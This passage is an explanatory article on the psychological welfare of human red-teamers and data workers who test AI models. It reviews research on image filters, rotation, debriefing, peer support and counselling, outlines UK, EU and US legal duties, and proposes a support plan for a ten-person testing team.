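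Suppose a tester reads 1,000 outputs a week, of which 100 are severe. Her employer buys software that handles 840 of them, including 40 of the severe ones. She now reads 160 outputs, of which 60 are severe, so the severe share has risen from 10% to 37.5% even though she sees fewer severe outputs. If the harm depends on how many severe outputs she reads, the software has helped her. But if her manager gives her more models to test until she is back to 1,000 outputs a week, she will read 375 severe ones at the same share. Employers should therefore track the number of severe outputs each tester reads as well as the hours saved.

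Testers who must view images can be shown altered versions. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, changed how images were displayed to reviewers during their normal work and measured their mood before and after. Turning images grey significantly reduced the emotional impact, but reviewers struggled with fully blurred images. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, tested six display designs on crowd workers. When workers could unblur the images themselves, the task upset them less and they stayed as fast and accurate as before.

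Both experiments measured feelings around the time of the task, so they don't show that grey images prevent illness. Grey images are also of little use to testers who work with text. A program could hide slurs or summarise a cruel passage until the tester clicks on it, but in instructions for making a weapon, the hidden detail may be what the tester has to judge. In the AURA study by Zhang and colleagues, one content worker said they viewed images unfiltered because they needed the context, while another said they could not do without the black-and-white filter.

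Sound is easier to remove, unless the tester is judging a voice model. Facebook's 2020 settlement with its moderators required tools that mute videos and show them in black and white by default. Respondents to the AURA survey rated controls for video and audio speed most useful, at 4.1. Automatic verification and automatic warnings each scored 3.9. These ratings are opinions from a sample with only nine red-teamers, and speed controls may be popular because they let people finish sooner. Still, people who worked longer without a break found blurring and blocked-out faces more useful, as we would expect if these tools gave them some relief.

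Many people in the same survey lacked such tools or did not use them. Of the 67 respondents, 26 could not use automatic clustering (which groups similar items), 23 had no automatic verification, and 24 could turn off video but never did. A filter that an employer installs but leaves off by default may therefore change very little.

Time limits and rotation spread the material over more people. Whether this helps depends on how harm grows with exposure. If ten hours a week does more than twice the damage of five, sharing the hours reduces the total harm. But if even a little exposure can make a susceptible person ill, rotation puts more susceptible people at risk. In Spence and DeMarco's study of moderators, only the daily viewers stood out as more distressed, which gives some support to rotation. If exposure caused that difference, keeping a tester off severe material for most of the week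 should do more good than an extra break each day.

### Changing the job

Pendse and colleagues borrow the idea of varied assignments from research on social workers, whose managers can protect them from compassion fatigue by giving each a mixed caseload. A red-teamer might spend one month on hate speech and the next on fraud. Microsoft's public guide to red teaming also suggests that managers consider switching assignments between rounds, mainly to keep testers creative. Testers need time to learn each new subject, though, and specialists such as virologists and hackers can't take over each other's work.

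Deadlines and pay can undo the benefits of a good rota. In 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which represents workers at Google's parent company and its suppliers, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 of them. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, covers people who rate search results, train chatbots or test them. A former contractor on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, described adversarial tests in which contractors had two hours to make the model fail and were paid nothing if they didn't. Under those terms, taking a break after reading something horrible could cost a tester their pay.

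Of the respondents, 69% had target times for their tasks, and more than half of those felt the targets were often too short for accurate work. Longer deadlines might therefore improve the tests as well as the testers' health. Salaried staff can face a milder version of the problem, and an hour set aside for wellbeing helps them little if they have to make it up later. A content worker in one of the AURA workshops would probably skip even a useful career event because it would take time from their required production hours.

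Police investigators who handle child abuse cases are often freer to take breaks and turn to colleagues when they need to, while managers make many content moderators account for their time, according to The Psychologist's *Invisible workers, hidden dangers*. This may be part of the reason police seem to cope better with similar material.

There is some evidence from ordinary workplaces that giving employees more say can improve their health. Egan, Bambra and colleagues (2007) reviewed 18 studies of employers that tried to increase staff control. Most of the studies in which control did increase found some benefit, but in two cases health worsened when the changes came alongside redundancies. An AI company could give testers a say over deadlines and topics, and require managers to reply in writing to any warning before release. If managers replied to every warning but never acted on any,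 testers might feel worse than before.

Employers can also tell testers what their work achieved. Pendse and colleagues suggest reporting which safety features a red team's findings led to, and Zhang and colleagues suggest a weekly newsletter. This should be easier for an AI company than for a police force, whose investigations may stay secret for years. Reporting fixes also gives the company a reason to make them, since a newsletter without any would discourage testers.

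If testers have the right to refuse a topic, the team needs spare capacity, or a colleague will have to take on the refused work. One participant in the AURA workshops had a similar worry, that flexible tools would let people push awkward cases onto their co-workers. Having two people judge each result creates a similar tension, because they share responsibility for the decision but both have to read the material. A sensible compromise is to use a second judge for decisions about release and for a sample of the rest. If the second judge reads one transcript in five, the team reads 20% more instead of twice as much.

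### De-roling and two kinds of debriefing

Pendse and colleagues describe one de-roling technique for leaving a character behind, in which the actor thinks of the role as a separate person, a friend who lent them certain traits. Red-teamers who have played a white supremacist may not want to think of that character as a friend, so the researchers suggest imagining someone who works alongside the tester instead. Actors also use a separate room and physical movement to mark the end of a role. People who test from home could mark it with a different user name, computer profile or chat application. Journalists who view violent footage use similar rituals, such as imagining that they are putting on a raincoat or that bulletproof glass covers the screen.

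These routines take little effort and are unlikely to hurt anyone, but the evidence for them is mostly the experience of teachers and performers. A red team could run its own trial. Ten testers could toss a coin after each of their 20 role-playing sessions, do the routine only if it landed heads, and record that evening whether the character was still on their minds. That would give about 100 sessions with the routine and 100 without. Each tester would have sessions of both kinds, so differences in temperament would largely cancel out. Testers would know when they had done the routine, so some of any benefit could come from expecting it to work.

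One red-teamer in the AURA study found walks or the video game Tetris enough after an occasional disturbing image, and thought that people who did such work all day should have to play it. The idea has some experimental support. Iyadurai and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 71 people in a hospital emergency department after road accidents either to recall the accident briefly and then play Tetris, or to keep an activity log. Those who played had 62% fewer intrusive memories over the following week. The theory is that the game competes for the visual imagination while the memory is still forming, so it may do less for someone troubled by text or guilt.

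Debriefing can mean two different things. In psychological debriefing, a counsellor meets someone soon after a traumatic event and talks through what happened and how they felt. Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) reviewed trials of single sessions for Cochrane, which pools medical evidence, and found that the sessions did not prevent PTSD or reduce distress. In one trial of burns patients, 26% of those debriefed had PTSD 13 months later, compared with 9% of those who were not. The debriefed patients had started with worse burns and more distress, which could explain some of the gap. The reviewers concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop.

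Pendse and colleagues propose regular conversations among co-workers about which attacks worked and how it felt to carry them out, so that red-teamers see that others react as they do and stop treating the reaction as a sign of bad character. The Cochrane review neither supports nor contradicts this proposal, because its trials mostly tested one-off sessions with individual victims of accidents, violence or illness. It does give employers a good reason to keep team discussions voluntary and not to press anyone to relive the worst transcript of the week.

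### Colleagues, counsellors and training

Eleven moderators who had seen child abuse material stressed the importance of support from co-workers when Spence, Harrison and colleagues interviewed them for *Content Moderators' Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online*. Based on these findings, *Content Moderator Brief No. 1* (2022), from Middlesex University's Centre for Abuse and Trauma Studies, recommends talking to people who see similar content, partly because many moderators fear traumatising their families by talking about it.

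The survey in *Content moderator coping strategies* seems to support this. It draws on the same sample of up to 188 moderators, about a third of whom had moderate to severe distress. The 83% who talked to colleagues about upsetting material had less distress, fewer trauma symptoms and better wellbeing than those who didn't. Talking to people outside work made no detectable difference. Moderators whose employers offered wellbeing services were also less distressed, but those who used the services were no better off than those who didn't.

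Counselling may still help despite this result, because people usually see a counsellor when they feel bad. Suppose moderators who go to counselling start with an average distress score of 15 and the others start with 11. If counselling lowers the score by 4 points, both groups will average 11 in the survey, and counselling will appear to have had no effect. The survey could also overstate the benefit of talking to colleagues, because depressed people often withdraw, and the few who talk to nobody may be on unfriendly teams.

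Moderators who felt able to talk to a manager were less distressed, but those who actually talked to one were not, which makes a simple causal explanation harder to believe. Perhaps what matters is knowing that help is available, or perhaps employers who offer help are also better in other ways. Some of the services may also have been poor or too general for the job. The survey did not record what kind of help each service offered or whether it came from a specialist.

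At the entertainment company that Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators who used the wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but not significantly less general distress. The difference in secondary trauma was only just statistically significant (p = 0.036), and the researchers tested three outcomes, so it could be chance. About 61% of the moderators said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health. These are decent reasons to keep the service, even without proof that it reduces illness.

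Peer support has been tested more strictly in the armed forces. British forces use Trauma Risk Management, a programme that trains ordinary members of a unit to spot colleagues who are struggling after a traumatic event and encourage them to get help. Greenberg, Langston and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 12 Royal Navy warships to use the programme or not. The programme made no significant difference to mental health or stigma, although ships that used it did better on discipline. Few traumatic events happened during the trial, so it was a weak test of the programme.

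Trials of group sessions for returning soldiers have also had mixed results. Adler, Bliese and colleagues (2009) found that among American soldiers who had seen heavy combat, those who attended a structured discussion with their platoon later had fewer PTSD symptoms than those who attended a standard class on stress. Mulligan, Fear and colleagues (2012) tested a British training course based on the same programme and found that it slightly reduced binge drinking but did not improve mental health. A red team might benefit from something similar, but its members do not live together and may never have met.

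For red teams, Pendse and colleagues suggest paying current and former content moderators to act as peer advocates. Testers would have to explain less to a moderator than to an ordinary therapist, and a moderator might be less easily shocked. But moderators would be hearing about disturbing material on top of what they have already seen in their own work, so employers should limit their hours too.

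The case for resilience training is weaker. Spence and DeMarco found less distress among moderators who tackled problems directly and more among those who avoided them, and they recommend training in the direct approach. But it is easier to tackle problems when you are well, and when the problems can be solved. A tester can plan around an unpleasant topic but can't do much about an impossible deadline. Training may also suit employers who don't want to change the schedule.

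### What the employers say they provide

Pendse and colleagues report that OpenAI stresses mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent when describing its work with outside red-teamers. Anthropic gave its early crowd workers warnings and advice on breaks, and measured its reviewers' moods. Microsoft's red team wrote in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that teams need ways for testers to disengage and resources to support their mental health. These are statements of principle or accounts of single projects, and a tester could not learn from them how many counselling sessions to expect or whether contractors can have them.

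The main public evidence of support at the AI Security Institute is that staff with stress reportedly received counselling. This suggests help was available to some of them, but doesn't show whether the institute paid for it or whether it worked.

Nobody outside these organisations appears to have checked what support they provide. The AURA study comes closest, because all its survey respondents said they had access to professional support such as therapy. But the researchers did not ask for employers' names, and companies helped pass on the invitation, so companies with poor support may have been less keen to take part. One interviewee involved in red teaming said that wellbeing sessions were not open to vendors, meaning people employed through outside suppliers, so a company can describe its support accurately even if many of its testers cannot use it.

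### Why testers avoid help

All 67 people in the AURA survey had access to professional support, but only 48 used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. Some didn't need it, such as one red-teamer who did not feel affected enough and several who did the work only occasionally. But organisers can't assume that people who don't use support don't need it. Gillespie and colleagues make this point about a public red-teaming event where nobody used the on-call therapists and the organisers took this as a sign that the event had been safe.

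Confidentiality agreements are one obstacle to getting support. A tester who isn't sure whether the agreement allows them to say "I got the model to explain how to poison a reservoir" may say nothing, even to a therapist. Employers could remove much of this worry with a clause that names the counsellors a tester may speak to freely. For secret government work, those counsellors might also need a security clearance.

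Staff also fear that confidential information will reach their employer. At Spence and DeMarco's company, 31% of moderators were at least somewhat concerned about the wellbeing service's confidentiality, and they scored about 5 points higher on the distress questionnaire than the other moderators. This fear has some basis. In 2019, The Intercept reported on a letter in which counsellors claimed they had been pressured to divulge confidential information about Facebook moderators. Yet in *Content moderator coping strategies*, people with this worry were no less likely to use the services. They may attend but hold back in sessions, which would make counselling less effective.

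Testers with a security clearance may have another reason to keep quiet about distress, because vetting officers can ask about mental health. Stigma discourages people from speaking up even where there is no vetting. Pendse and colleagues describe newsrooms in which photographers hint at distress through metaphors because saying it plainly would cost them respect. They suggest having a staff member who knows the culture well enough to notice these hints. Counselling can also be badly designed. One worker in the AURA study thought therapy at work was a waste because they weren't allowed to discuss problems from outside work.

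The main problem for many contractors is that their employer offers no support. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 62% said that their employer offered no mental health support, 22% could have therapy by phone or video, 11% had paid wellness time, and 1% had a timed limit on sensitive content. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer, and with a median wage of $15 an hour, few could easily pay for a private therapist.

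Employers had asked 70% of respondents to sign a consent form for sensitive material. Most said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11% believed they would lose the job if they didn't sign. One worker with complex PTSD said the worst part was having to stay silent for fear of dismissal. When asked what would help, 63% wanted paid wellness time and 35% wanted to be able to opt out of sensitive work.

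These percentages probably don't hold for data workers in general. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, and unhappy people have more reason to answer a union's survey. The report also gives the share of independent contractors as 23% in one place and 19% in another. Still, only 1% of respondents had a timed limit, and the bias would have to be very large for this protection to be common. When the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the results, it stressed that poor conditions were not confined to poorer countries. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* points out a further difficulty for workers in those countries, where mental health professionals are scarce and reviewers work in many languages.

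### What the law requires

British employers must protect their employees' health, including mental health, as far as is reasonably practicable. They must assess the risks, and those with five or more employees must write down the main findings. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, asks them to consider the demands of the work, how much control people have over it, support, relationships, people's roles and how the organisation handles change. The duties extend in part to contractors affected by the work. Government bodies such as the AI Security Institute have these duties too, but the regulator can only censure them, not prosecute them.

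A tester whose work makes them ill can sue for negligence if the employer should have foreseen it. In *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), the Court of Appeal said that an employer that offered confidential counselling was unlikely to be in breach of its duty of care. The court narrowed this in *Intel v Daw* (2007). An overworked employee had repeatedly told her managers that she could not cope, and offering counselling was no defence because it could not reduce her workload. The same reasoning could apply to a tester who keeps warning that the launch schedule is making them ill.

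European Union law ranks measures in much the same order as the list at the start of this section. Under the 1989 framework directive on health and safety, employers must avoid risks where they can, tackle the rest at source, and put collective protection ahead of individual protection. A directive on screen work requires employers to look for problems of mental stress. A newer directive requires digital labour platforms to assess the psychosocial risks of the automated systems that manage their workers, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

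American federal law is weaker on this point. Employers must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause "death or serious physical harm", but no federal standard deals specifically with disturbing content. States differ on whether workers can claim compensation for a mental illness without a physical injury. These protections usually don't cover genuinely independent contractors.

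ISO 45003, an international guideline from 2021, describes how to manage psychological risks at work, including workload, lack of control over one's work, poor support and isolation. It is voluntary, and following it improves an employer's written procedures but does not necessarily make staff healthier. A tester could still use it to ask who in the company is responsible for assessing the psychological risk of red teaming.

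### The lawsuit against Scale AI

In January 2025, six former Scale AI contractors sued the company in federal court in California. They claimed they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse, including child abuse, without proper psychological support, and that they developed conditions such as PTSD. They also claimed the company had misled them about the work and retaliated when people asked for help. They sought damages, new safety rules and a programme to monitor workers' health.

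Scale AI rejected the claims. It said that it warns contributors about sensitive content, lets them opt out at any time and gives them access to wellness programmes. It also said that it does not accept projects that may include child sexual abuse material. A written prompt about child abuse does not necessarily involve such material, so the two accounts do not necessarily conflict on this point.

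Unlike the moderators who sued Facebook, the workers in this case say that writing the material harmed them, as well as looking at it. A court that examined this claim closely would need medical evidence on a question that researchers have barely studied. The court might never reach that question, since the parties could settle or argue mainly about whether the workers were really employees. It is unclear how far the case has progressed.

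### A support plan for ten testers

The plan below is for a team that tests models for abusive and dangerous content. "Tested" means someone has measured the effect in a controlled experiment with content reviewers. "Borrowed" means the measure comes from another job. "Untested" means it is only a reasonable idea.

| Measure | In practice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images | Grey by default, with a blur that the tester can lift | Tested on moderators and crowd workers, short-term mood only |
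| Automatic sorting | Software grades the clear cases, and the manager counts severe items per person | Untested as a health measure |
| Time limit | At most 90 minutes of severe material a day, on three days a week | Borrowed from content moderation, but these numbers are untested |
| Varied assignments | A new topic every month where expertise allows | Borrowed from social work |
| Right to refuse | Another task at the same pay, with no reason required | Untested |
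| Second judge | Someone who has not talked to the model checks every release verdict | Untested as a health measure |
| Say in release | Managers answer each warning in writing before launch | Untested |
| De-roling | Ten minutes after each role-playing session, before any other work | Borrowed from acting |
| Team discussion | One voluntary hour every two weeks, in working time | Borrowed from acting |
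| Peer supporter | A trained colleague who manages nobody on the team | Borrowed from the armed forces, with mixed results |
| Counselling | An outside specialist who gives the employer no names, open to contractors | Borrowed from content moderation, with unclear results |

The 90-minute limit is how long the typical red-teamer in the AURA study worked in a day without a break, so it is a starting point and has not been proven safe. Under this limit, each tester can do 4.5 hours of severe material a week, and the team can do 45. If the tests require 40 hours a week, the team can still finish them if one person opts out, which leaves 40.5 hours. If two people opt out, only 36 hours are left, and the manager has to drop some tests, automate more or hire someone. It is better to plan for this before anyone opts out, because the second person who asks to will otherwise feel responsible for the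 shortfall.

The routines take little time by comparison. Ten minutes after each of three sessions adds up to five hours a week across the team, and the discussions take another five on average. Together, that is less than 3% of the team's time in a 37-hour week. If an employer can't spare that much, its deadline is probably too tight for the rest of the plan to work either.

The team should also keep track of how testers are doing. Pendse and colleagues describe a method from journalism in which people list their own early signs of stress in their behaviour, emotions, physical state and beliefs about the point of the work. One tester might start missing deadlines, while another might feel sick or decide that red teaming is futile. Each tester can keep this list private and use it to decide when to ask for a change of topic. Any questionnaire should go to an outside body that combines the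 answers with those of other teams, because in a group of ten a manager could easily guess who had reported trouble sleeping.
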